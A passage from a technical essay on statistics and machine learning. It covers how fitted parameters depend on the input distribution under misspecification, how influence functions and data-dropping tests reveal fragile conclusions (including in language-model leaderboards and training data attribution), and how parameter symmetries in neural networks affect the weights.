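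The definition also suggests checking whether a coefficient moves when the model is refitted with extra weight on the data in one part of the input range. Buja and colleagues did this with counts of homeless people in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient for the percentage of residents from minorities was 0.12, smaller than its standard error, which would normally be read as little sign of a link. The coefficient became negative when tracts with a low minority share got extra weight, and positive when tracts with a high share did. The coefficient for the percentage of industrial buildings was the most stable, though it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

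Buja and colleagues regard exact well-specification as an ideal and expect some degree of misspecification in real data. If a coefficient barely changes in the reweighting check, that does not prove it is well-specified, because some other change in the inputs might still move it.

### Disagreement between studies

As the table above shows, two research groups can fit the same model to the same variables and report slopes of 1 and 3 without either making an error, even if a single law holds in both populations. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, often find such differences and call them parameter heterogeneity. Buja and colleagues argue that these differences can arise when the studies' input distributions differ and the model is misspecified.

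A plot would reveal the problem if there were only one input, but with several it can be nearly impossible to diagnose from published summaries. For example, a side effect might occur in every patient who takes both drug A and drug B, and in no one else. At each of two hospitals, 20% of patients take A and 20% take B. At the first, the prescriptions are independent, so 4% of patients take both; at the second, 10% do. A linear regression of the side effect on the two drugs gives each drug a coefficient of 0.20 at the first hospital and 0.36 at the second. If each hospital's paper reported only the percentage of patients who took each drug, the inputs would look identical.

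Misspecification is harder to detect when the inputs cover a narrow range. When a line is fitted to y = x² over an interval of width w, its largest error is w²/6. Between 1 and 2 that is 0.17, which a plot of the residuals might well show. Between 1 and 1.1 it is 0.0017, which a little measurement noise would hide in any sample of realistic size. The second analyst would find an excellent fit with a slope of 2.1, and nothing in the data would show that the slope is different elsewhere. Adding input variables does not necessarily make misspecification easier to detect. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Enno Mammen which implies, roughly, that in models with many input variables the residuals look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like.

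Old coefficients can still be useful if the inputs have not moved far. Lars Kai Hansen, in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, fitted lines to noisy values of sin(x)/x, using 1,000 old examples from a wide range of inputs and ten new ones from a narrower range further along. One method pulled the new coefficients towards the old ones, and another pulled them towards zero. Across 50 simulations with new inputs centred on 3, pulling towards the old coefficients gave consistently better predictions. When the new inputs were centred on 4.5, pulling towards zero was as good or better.

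### The general result for maximum likelihood

Least squares is a special case of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Classifiers and language models are also usually trained by maximum likelihood, since their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct output. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) established what maximum likelihood estimates converge to when the model is wrong.

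The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model distribution f approximates a true distribution g:

D(g‖f) = E[log(g(Y)/f(Y))], averaged over Y drawn from g.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it is not symmetric. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is 0.51, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model gives heads a 50% chance, it is 0.37. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₀ and μ₁, it is (μ₁ − μ₀)²/2σ², so minimising it means minimising a squared error.

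Lecture notes from Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-probability over the sample. As the sample grows, this average approaches

E[log f(Y; θ)] = E[log g(Y)] − D(g‖f_θ).

Because E[log g(Y)] does not involve θ, the best θ is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. Under some technical conditions, the estimate converges to this θ, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. If the model is correct, the pseudo-true value is the true value.

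A model fitted at its pseudo-true value can get one feature of the world right and another wrong. Suppose waiting times at a bus stop are uniform between zero and two minutes, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution. The fitted rate is one divided by the average wait, so the model gets the average of one minute right. But it gives a 13.5% chance of waiting more than two minutes, which never happens. White warns that the estimate may or may not be consistent for the particular quantity of interest. Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, lists how to interpret such parameters among the topics that still need to be better understood. A later section discusses whether they are worth knowing.

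For a model that predicts y from x, maximum likelihood minimises the divergence averaged over the inputs:

Σ P(x) × D(P(y|x) ‖ f(y|x; θ)), summed over every x.

P(x) supplies the weights in this average. If the model class contains the truth, a single θ makes the divergence zero at every x, so it is optimal under any weights. Tian (2024) uses this argument in *Lecture 3* to explain why a correct model needs no adjustment for covariate shift. If the model class does not contain the truth, every θ fits better at some inputs than at others, so the pseudo-true value is a compromise that usually changes with the weights. The slopes of 1 and 3 for y = x² are two such compromises.

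The convergence result assumes that the divergence has a unique minimum, but parameter symmetries rule this out for most neural networks. For those networks, the argument can at best show that the learned function depends on where the inputs lie. It does not identify a limit for any single weight.

### A missing input

A coefficient can also change because of an input that nobody recorded. Suppose crop yield y depends on rainfall x₁ and soil quality x₂ through y = x₁ + x₂. Both inputs are in standardised units, with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is ρ. A researcher who measures only rainfall obtains the slope

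Cov(x₁, y) / Var(x₁) = Cov(x₁, x₁) + Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1 + ρ.

The fitted coefficient combines rain's contribution with the part of the soil's contribution that rain can predict. Even if rain and soil affect the crop in the same way at two sites, the coefficient is 1.8 at the site where the wet fields have good soil (ρ = 0.8) and 0.5 at the site where they have poor soil (ρ = −0.5).

If the model fitted at the first site were used at the second, its mean squared error would be 2.44, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring rainfall and always predicting the average yield.

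For a model with both inputs, the difference between the sites is a covariate shift, because the joint distribution of rain and soil differs while P(y|x₁, x₂) is the same. For the model with rainfall alone, it is a concept shift. If the inputs are normally distributed, the average yield for a given rainfall is

E[y|x₁] = x₁ + E[x₂|x₁] = (1 + ρ)x₁,

so P(y|x₁) itself differs between the sites. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift thus depends on which inputs the model has. David Corfield, a philosopher who contributed a chapter to the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, makes this point in general terms: some dataset shifts arise because people ignored a feature of how the data came about, and would have been covariate shifts if they had recorded it.

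This case is harder to detect than a line fitted to a curve. Rainfall has the same distribution at both sites, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the difference. Within each site, average yield is an exactly linear function of rainfall, so the reweighting check would not reveal it either. A coefficient can be well-specified in the sense of Buja and colleagues and still not apply at another site, because their definition holds P(y|x) fixed.

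Buja and colleagues reject the term "omitted-variable bias", which many textbooks would apply to the slopes of 1.8 and 0.5, when the aim is only to describe associations. They regard the slope of yield on rainfall and the slope of yield on rainfall among fields with equal soil as two different quantities, neither of which is a faulty version of the other. That seems right for someone who wants to predict yields at one site from rainfall records. But a farmer deciding whether to irrigate needs to know the causal effect, which is 1 in this example, and would be misled by either of the one-input slopes.

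### Should a model adjust for covariate shift?

Because the fitted coefficients depend on P(x), an analyst who knows the deployment inputs can give more weight to training examples whose inputs are common in deployment, to obtain coefficients that suit the new conditions. Shimodaira proposed this method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and a later section explains it. Storkey, however, argues that covariate shift gives no fundamental reason to change a model of P(y|x).

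Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira give an example in which adjusting helps. The true relation is y = x³ − x plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Training inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while deployment inputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula for β(P) gives a slope of 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the deployment inputs, so an unadjusted line would slope the wrong way in deployment. Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a weighted line to 100 training examples, and it was close to an ordinary line fitted to 100 fresh examples from the deployment distribution.

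Storkey does not dispute such results but explains them differently. Weighting gives little or no weight to much of the training data, so the fitted line describes only a small region. In effect, the analyst has replaced one line for the whole range with a separate line for each region, but fitted only the one needed. Together, the local lines would describe both the training and deployment data well, with no adjustment for the shift. Storkey calls the benefit of weighting computational because it avoids fitting lines that nobody will use.

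Shimodaira and Storkey accept the same mathematics. Shimodaira also shows that, if the model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice in large samples and weighting only adds variance. They disagree about what an analyst can change. Shimodaira treats the model class as fixed and wrong, and looks for the member that fits best in the deployment region. Storkey assumes the analyst can switch to a class rich enough to describe the whole relation.

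How realistic that assumption is depends on the model and the amount of data. In the closing discussion of the 2009 book, Shimodaira gives the example of research on evolutionary trees, where DNA data had accumulated so quickly that the available models were always far from the truth relative to the amount of data. Shimodaira also says that practitioners often prefer models with few parameters because they want to interpret them. Arthur Gretton, who also worked on weighting methods, reports that with plenty of data and careful model selection, weighting made a fairly small difference and did not always help. It helped more when the analyst had deliberately chosen a simpler model, as brain-imaging researchers often do with linear classifiers. This supports Storkey on prediction with ample data, and Shimodaira on the small, readable models whose coefficients people most want to interpret.

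### Very flexible models

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that models which are too complex have a huge variance. They are replying to a common criticism of weighting, that one could always use a very flexible model instead, since a rich enough model needs no adjustment.

The example of y = x² shows how large the variance can be. Suppose an analyst has 100 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the outputs, and needs a prediction at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Standard formulas give these approximate results:

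| Fitted model | Mean squared error on new data between 0 and 1 | Average prediction at x = 2 | Standard error of that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0158 | 1.83 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 0.0103 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Cubic | 0.0104 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 0.0106 | 4 | 57 |

The straight line's predictions vary little from fit to fit, but they are wrong on average. The three curved models can all represent the true relationship, and their predictions are right on average, but a single fit of the fifth-degree polynomial could easily predict −50 or 60. In theory, its standard error would fall to zero with unlimited data, but reducing it to the quadratic's 0.3 would take more than three million examples.

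The analyst could not easily have picked the quadratic by testing, because the curved models have almost the same error on new data from the training range. Sugiyama and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation, which scores models on held-out parts of the training data, gives heavily biased estimates of error in deployment. Finding a model of the right complexity means comparing candidates that include misspecified ones, so they conclude that the comparison itself needs weights. Weighting would not help in this example, because there are no training inputs above 1 to weight. The analyst would need outside knowledge, such as a physical reason to expect a quadratic.

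Regularisation tames the variance of flexible models, but it makes the parameters depend on the inputs again. Take a true relation y = 2x, with inputs that average zero, and fit the slope b with a penalty of λb². With unlimited data the fitted slope is

b = 2 Var(x) / (Var(x) + λ).

For λ = 1, the fitted coefficient is 1 if the inputs have a variance of 1, and 1.8 if they have a variance of 9. The model class contains the true relationship in both cases. Buja and colleagues derive the same effect for any number of inputs, and find that it disappears only if the penalty is proportional to E[XX']. Analysts usually weaken the penalty as the sample grows, so the dependence fades in the limit, but it remains in any finite sample where the penalty noticeably changes the fit.

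Storkey's example of a model that needs no adjustment is the Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves, favouring smooth ones, and updates those probabilities as data come in. Adding an input with an unknown output does not change its predictions anywhere else, so information about where the deployment inputs lie makes no difference to it. The standard support vector machine, a widely used classifier, lacks this property. The location of the labelled training inputs still affects a Gaussian process's predictions, because far from those inputs a typical Gaussian process reverts to its user's initial assumptions.

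Flexible models largely solve the prediction problem where plentiful training data cover the deployment region, but a single coefficient still depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose a model has learned the curve y = x² perfectly. The slope at each point is 2x, so summarising it in one number requires averaging over some distribution of inputs. The average slope is 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2.

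## How a few data points can change a parameter

With unlimited data, a fitted coefficient settles at its pseudo-true value. With a finite sample it lands somewhere nearby, and another sample from the same population would give a different number. The standard error estimates how much the coefficient would vary over repeated samples, expressed as a standard deviation. For the slope of a line fitted to n points, the usual formula is

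SE² = s² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where s² = Σrᵢ² / (n − 2).

Here x̄ is the average input, and the residual rᵢ is yᵢ minus the height of the fitted line at xᵢ. The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the noise is equally large everywhere. The sandwich formula drops both assumptions:

SE² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² rᵢ² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]².

The usual formula averages all the squared residuals. The sandwich formula keeps each one with its own input, so a large residual far from the average input adds more uncertainty than the same residual near the average. With several inputs, the formula becomes (X'X)⁻¹(X'DX)(X'X)⁻¹, where X is the table of inputs with one row per example and D is a diagonal matrix of the squared residuals. The formula gets its name from the two identical outer factors, called the bread.

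Halbert White showed that this formula is correct in large samples when the noise is uneven. Buja and colleagues draw attention to White's less familiar result that it also stays correct when the true relation is curved. The formula requires little more than independent draws from one population. It measures how far the estimate tends to fall from the pseudo-true value. It doesn't correct the mismatch between the model and the curve, so the pseudo-true value itself may be of little use.

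The choice of formula can change what an analyst reports. Buja and colleagues used both formulas in a regression of homelessness on the features of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and by convention the coefficient counts as statistically significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2.

| Input | Coefficient | Usual SE | Sandwich SE | Usual t | Sandwich t |
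|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| % industrial buildings | 0.905 | 0.321 | 0.592 | 2.82 | 1.53 |
| % commercial buildings | 0.737 | 0.273 | 0.397 | 2.70 | 1.86 |
| % vacant buildings | 4.629 | 0.901 | 1.363 | 5.14 | 3.40 |
| Median income ($1,000s) | −0.183 | 0.187 | 0.108 | −0.98 | −1.70 |

Two apparently solid findings become doubtful, while the evidence on income gets stronger. Buja and colleagues checked the sandwich values with the bootstrap. They drew 505 tracts at random from the data with replacement, refitted the model, and repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of the refitted coefficients came close to the sandwich values (0.577 for industrial buildings). However, the sandwich formula is less precise than the usual one when the model is correct, and a few outlying observations can distort it badly.

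### The influence of one point

A standard error adds up contributions from every data point. Giving one point slightly more weight and measuring how the fitted parameters change shows how much that point matters.

At the fitted value θ̂, the gradients of the loss over all the training points add up to zero. Now add weight ε to one point z. The new parameters θ̂ + δ must satisfy

Σ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ̂ + δ) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂ + δ) = 0.

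For a small δ, the first sum is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at θ̂. H describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. In the second term, the effect of δ is a small number times a small number and can be ignored. This leaves Hδ + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂) ≈ 0, so

δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The influence of z is therefore −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂) per unit of added weight ε. Deleting z means setting ε = −1. The formula is useful because it estimates the effect of deleting any point without refitting the model.

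For the slope of a least-squares line, a point's influence is (x − x̄)r / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². A point has a large influence if it lies far from both the average input and the line. The squares of these influences add up to exactly the sandwich formula above.

A line fitted to five points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 2, 3, 2, 3, 0 has a slope of −0.28. The average input is 4 and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is 50. The last point's residual is −0.32, so its influence is 6 × (−0.32)/50 = −0.038, and the formula predicts that deleting it would raise the slope to −0.24. Refitting the line to the other four points gives a slope of +0.20.

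| Point (x, y) | Residual | Leverage | Slope without it, first-order estimate | Slope without it, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.84 | 0.38 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| (2, 3) | 0.44 | 0.28 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| (3, 2) | −0.28 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| (10, 0) | −0.32 | 0.92 | −0.24 | +0.20 |

The estimate is good for the middle points but very poor for the last point, which matters most. It even assigns a larger influence to the first point than to the last.

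Leverage accounts for the failure. It measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself, and for a straight line it equals

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

If the last point's y rose by 1, the line at x = 10 would rise by 0.92, which is the point's leverage, h. The point has pulled the line down so close to itself that its residual is only 0.32, which makes it look harmless. The line through the other four points passes 4 units above it. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) restates a formula from classical regression diagnostics showing that the exact effect of deleting a point is the first-order effect divided by 1 − h. Deleting the last point therefore changes the slope by 0.0384/0.08 = 0.48, from −0.28 to +0.20. The first-order estimate is nearly exact when h is near zero and far too small when h is near one.

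First-order estimates can also be wrong about groups of points. If the data contained the point (10, 0) twice, the slope would be −0.30. Deleting one copy would change it only to −0.28, because the other copy would still lower the slope, but deleting both would again give +0.20. Adding the two copies' first-order influences predicts a slope of −0.28 after both are deleted. Konrad and Kuschnig warn that first-order methods systematically underestimate the effects of sets of points and of extreme single points.

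### Searching for the points that would reverse a conclusion

Suppose a study finds a positive effect, and we want to know how little data we would have to remove to make it negative. Testing every subset would take too long. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) calculate that testing every group of five in a dataset of 1,000 cells, at a minute per analysis, would take more than 15 million years.

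Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager found a shortcut for finding the group of k points whose deletion would change a result most. They first circulated it in 2020, and it appeared in two parts in a 2026 special issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which its editors introduce in *15 new articles on statistical workflow* (2026). To first order, the effect of deleting a group is the sum of the effects of deleting its members, so the group consists of the k points whose individual deletion would push the result furthest in the chosen direction. The analyst fits the model once, calculates each point's influence, sorts the points by influence and deletes from the top of the list until the predicted result changes sign. They then refit the model once without those points to check the prediction. A confirmed reversal holds however rough the approximation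 was, but if the method finds none, some other small group might still reverse the result.

Broderick and co-authors applied this to well-known economic experiments. One was a trial of microcredit (small loans to households that banks do not usually serve) among about 16,500 households in Mexico. Another studied Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A third measured how cash gifts to poor Mexican households affected their spending and that of better-off neighbours who received nothing.

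| Outcome | Full-sample effect (SE) | Dropped | Effect after refit (SE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, business profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 household | 0.40 (3.19) |
| Microcredit, business profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 15 households (0.09%) | 7.03 (2.55) |
| Medicaid lottery, share not depressed | 0.023 (0.007) | 225 people (0.97%) | −0.015 (0.007) |
| Cash gifts, neighbours' spending | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 households (0.70%) | −0.6 (6.8) |
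| Cash gifts, recipients' spending | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 households (6.6%) | −2.6 (3.5) |

In the microcredit trial, the first-order formula predicted that deleting the one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and the refit agreed almost exactly. The approximation works here because the regression only compares two group averages, so each household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. The deleted household must therefore have reported an extraordinary profit or loss. Removing outliers in advance does not guarantee robustness. The cash-gift study excluded households with very high spending, but dropping three of the remaining neighbours was still enough to make that effect statistically insignificant.

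The Medicaid result is the more surprising one, because its effect was more than three standard errors from zero. The reason lies in how the two measures add up the same influences. The squared standard error is the sum of their squares, so a typical influence has size SE/√n. If the influences follow a bell curve, the most extreme 1% on one side average about 2.7 times that size. There are 0.01n of them, so deleting them shifts the estimate by

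0.01n × 2.7 × SE/√n ≈ 0.027 × √n × SE.

With 10,000 points the shift is 2.7 standard errors, and with a million points it is 27. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error, but the shift caused by deleting the worst 1% stays about the same in absolute terms. Whether that deletion can overturn a result depends mainly on the size of the effect compared with the variation between individuals. It can overturn a finding of a small average effect in a varied population at any sample size, even if the model is correct and the data contain no errors. By the same reasoning, it can always overturn a finding of "no significant effect" in a large enough sample.

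### Whether the worst case is the right test

A correct model can fail the test, so it is unclear what a failure shows. Every dataset has a most influential group of points, and a search for that group is bound to find something alarming. Konrad and Kuschnig object that the earlier work gave no way to distinguish excessive influence from the influence that would arise by chance.

Their test for linear regression builds a benchmark by setting the suspect points aside, dividing the rest of the data into blocks and finding the largest influence in each block. It then fits a distribution to these maxima and calculates how often chance alone would produce an influence as large as the observed one. The right distribution depends on the data. If the inputs or residuals have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, a small group of points can have an almost unlimited effect even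 when nothing is wrong.

In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 changes the coefficient for one racial category from −0.041 to a significant +0.112. This change is within the expected range under a test for excessive influence. Removing a different group of 17 only moves the coefficient to −0.022, but their influence is excessive under the same test (p = 0.019). A reversed sign is therefore a poor guide to whether the removed points had excessive influence. In a dataset of 1,295 sparrows, a single bird raises the slope between head and leg size from 0.011 to 0.219. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered its two measurements in the wrong columns.

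They also apply the test to a disputed finding that rugged terrain, which generally goes with lower incomes, benefits African economies. The Seychelles have far more influence on the estimated effect than chance would explain. When the Seychelles are grouped with another country, the result depends on which one. Their joint influence with Rwanda is excessive (p = 0.001), but their joint influence with Lesotho is not (p = 0.216).

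The two tests address different concerns. Konrad and Kuschnig look for points that do not belong with the rest. Broderick and co-authors examine whether a result can be used elsewhere, since the people a policy will reach are never a random draw from the population studied. If the neighbours in another region included slightly fewer households of the kind that produced the effect, the conclusion might not hold there, however ordinary those households are. But no ordinary difference between regions removes exactly the 1% of people whose removal would do most to overturn the conclusion. Passing the worst-case test is therefore strong reassurance about small changes in the population, while failing it is only a reason to look at the influential points and claim less about the average.

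In a blog post, *Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation and P-hacking* (2021), Giordano credits Michael Wiebe with discovering that the test can help expose p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a significant result. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a p-hacked estimate usually exceeds two standard errors by a small margin, and deleting 1% of 10,000 points can shift an estimate by more than that margin.

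Shiffman and colleagues adapted the method to studies of which genes are more active in diseased cells than in healthy ones. In gut cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis, dropping less than 1% of the cells reversed the finding for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell reversed it for hundreds. Biologists usually summarise such results as a list of the ten most affected groups of genes, and dropping one cell could replace two or more groups even on that list.

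### Rankings of language models

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by votes. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The scores are parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, so the same search applies to them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for votes whose removal would change the leader and refitted the scores to confirm each change. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. The two leading models were versions of GPT-4, and in both votes the second-placed version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such votes have unusual influence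 because the residual (the outcome minus its predicted probability) is close to its maximum of one when a strong favourite loses.

| Source of the comparisons | Dropped to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
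| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart. Huang and colleagues confirm that pairs with similar scores are the easiest to swap. The two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, and the sensible conclusion is that the votes could not separate them. The ranking is more fragile than the scores because it turns a negligible difference between two parameters into first and second place. Replacing human voters with AI judges made no consistent difference.

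### Influence in large networks

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a model behave as it does. The field took up influence functions after Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The aim is usually to predict a change in an output, such as the probability the model gives to a sentence, because a change in any one weight means little by itself. The prediction is the estimated change in the weights multiplied by the gradient of the output.

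The derivation above doesn't fit large networks well. Training normally stops before the gradients add up to zero. The matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a trillion entries in H, and parameter symmetries can make H non-invertible. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual remedies. Some methods replace H with a simpler matrix, some compress the gradients into fewer dimensions, and some track an example's effect through the steps of training.

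The obvious way to check such an estimate is to retrain the network without those examples. One standard measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the estimates predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute, so *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies mainly on a less demanding test and uses full retraining to validate it. The test measures how much the top-ranked examples raise the probability of a given sentence. Examples chosen at random scored lowest, as expected.

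When researchers have changed a language model's training data and measured the effect, influence estimates have often matched it poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data, the text used in the main stage of training, did not include an explicit check that the highest-scoring examples were relevant to the behaviour under study. A passage might score highly for a question about a city's founding date because it mentions the city, even if it does not give the date.

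The comparison with retraining is noisy, because a new random seed changes the network even when the data stay the same. Suppose that removing one document lowers the probability of some answer by 0.1 percentage points, while changing the seed alone makes that probability vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The effect would be almost impossible to detect from one run with the document and one without, and would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 runs of each kind. A weak match between an influence estimate and a single retrained model may therefore reflect a bad estimate, a noisy comparison or both. Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to see, but first-order estimates are least reliable for large groups.

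Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead try to predict how the dataset affects the distribution of outputs over training runs. They find that some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. For example, adding a document might make half the runs more confident of an answer and the other half less. They also show that influence functions arise in this setting as the limit of a method that differentiates through every step of training. This derivation doesn't need the usual assumption that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so it gives influence functions a firmer basis in neural networks than the classical derivation does. However, the influence functions then describe a population of possible networks more than the one a developer has trained.

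Developers choosing data for their next model may not need an exact account of how training examples affected the last one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge attribution methods by whether they improve pretraining decisions given the same resources. It also points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

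## Different weights that compute the same function

A new random seed can change almost every weight in a network, but some of that change does not affect what the network computes because of parameter symmetries.

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units. Unit j multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a number bⱼ (its bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight vⱼ. The output is the sum over the units:

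f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

### Reordering and rescaling

Units can trade places, as in Laura's network, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, let W₁ hold the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing weights and b the biases, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Then

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b).

P can move outside σ because σ acts on each unit separately, and Pᵀ then undoes the reordering. A single layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10^1166, compared with at most about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a count of about 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

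Another symmetry comes from the most common choice of σ, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so

(v/α) ReLU(αw·x + αb) = v ReLU(w·x + b).

An incoming weight of 0.3 could be 3 or 3,000 without changing the function, as long as the unit's other weights change to match. Each hidden unit has its own α, so each accounts for one degree of freedom that has no effect on the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) shows that the set of functions such networks can compute has an effective dimension of S − H, where S is the number of parameters and H is the number of hidden units that can be rescaled. A network with 10 inputs, 512 hidden units and one output has 6,145 parameters, counting biases, but an effective dimension of 5,633.

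The activation function tanh, common in older networks, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Tanh does not allow rescaling.

The learning setup partly determines which of the equivalent settings training produces. Deng and colleagues note that gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the sum of a ReLU unit's squared incoming parameters and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The initial values therefore determine this difference, as they did for the two thermometer weights. A penalty on squared weights pulls the two sums towards each other but does not affect the order of the units.

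### An average that computes nothing

The function f(x) = x is easy to build from two ReLU units, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Here are four settings of the weights, with all biases at zero:

| | Unit 1, in | Unit 1, out | Unit 2, in | Unit 2, out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of these two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
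| Original with one weight removed | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | ReLU(x) |

Swapping the units changes the sign of every weight but does not change the function the network computes. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives a network that outputs 0 for every input.

The distance between weight vectors is just as misleading. The original and swapped weight vectors are 4 apart, while the original is only 1 away from the network in the last row, which gets every negative input wrong. Rescaling the first unit by α = 100 would move the weights a distance of 99 without changing the function. Neither single weights nor the distance between weight vectors meaningfully measures how two networks differ until someone aligns them.

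### How far the function determines the weights

Identifiability is the reverse problem of whether two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, up to known symmetries. Zhao and colleagues credit Héctor Sussmann (1992) and Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel (1993) with showing that, under certain conditions, the function a tanh network computes determines its architecture and its weights, up to reordering and sign flips. The conditions have to exclude networks with redundant units. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function.

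ReLU networks can have more freedom than reordering and rescaling allow. The network in the table is an example, since

ReLU(x + 5) − ReLU(−x − 5) − 5 = x

as well. Both units now switch on or off at x = −5 instead of 0, which no reordering or rescaling could achieve. Deeper networks can also contain units that never switch on. A unit in the second layer receives only outputs of ReLU, which are never negative, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs 0 and small changes to them do nothing.

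Deng and colleagues prove that, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations that preserve the function for every setting of the weights. The examples above are consistent with this result because their extra freedom exists only at particular settings. How often training reaches such settings is less clear. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which extra symmetries became rarer as the input and the layers got wider, and more common as networks got deeper.

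When a network's function determines its weights, someone without access to the weights can sometimes recover them. Deng and colleagues cite several algorithms that reconstruct a ReLU network, up to reordering and rescaling of its units, from its outputs on chosen inputs. They work by finding the inputs at which units switch on or off.

Attention layers, which language models use to pass information between tokens, have a larger symmetry. Such a layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices Q, K, V and O. Q and K affect the output only through the product QKᵀ, which determines how much each token draws on each other token. V and O likewise matter only through VOᵀ, which determines what it takes from them. As with the number g in the b·a·x example, any invertible matrix U cancels out:

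(QU)(K(U⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QUU⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

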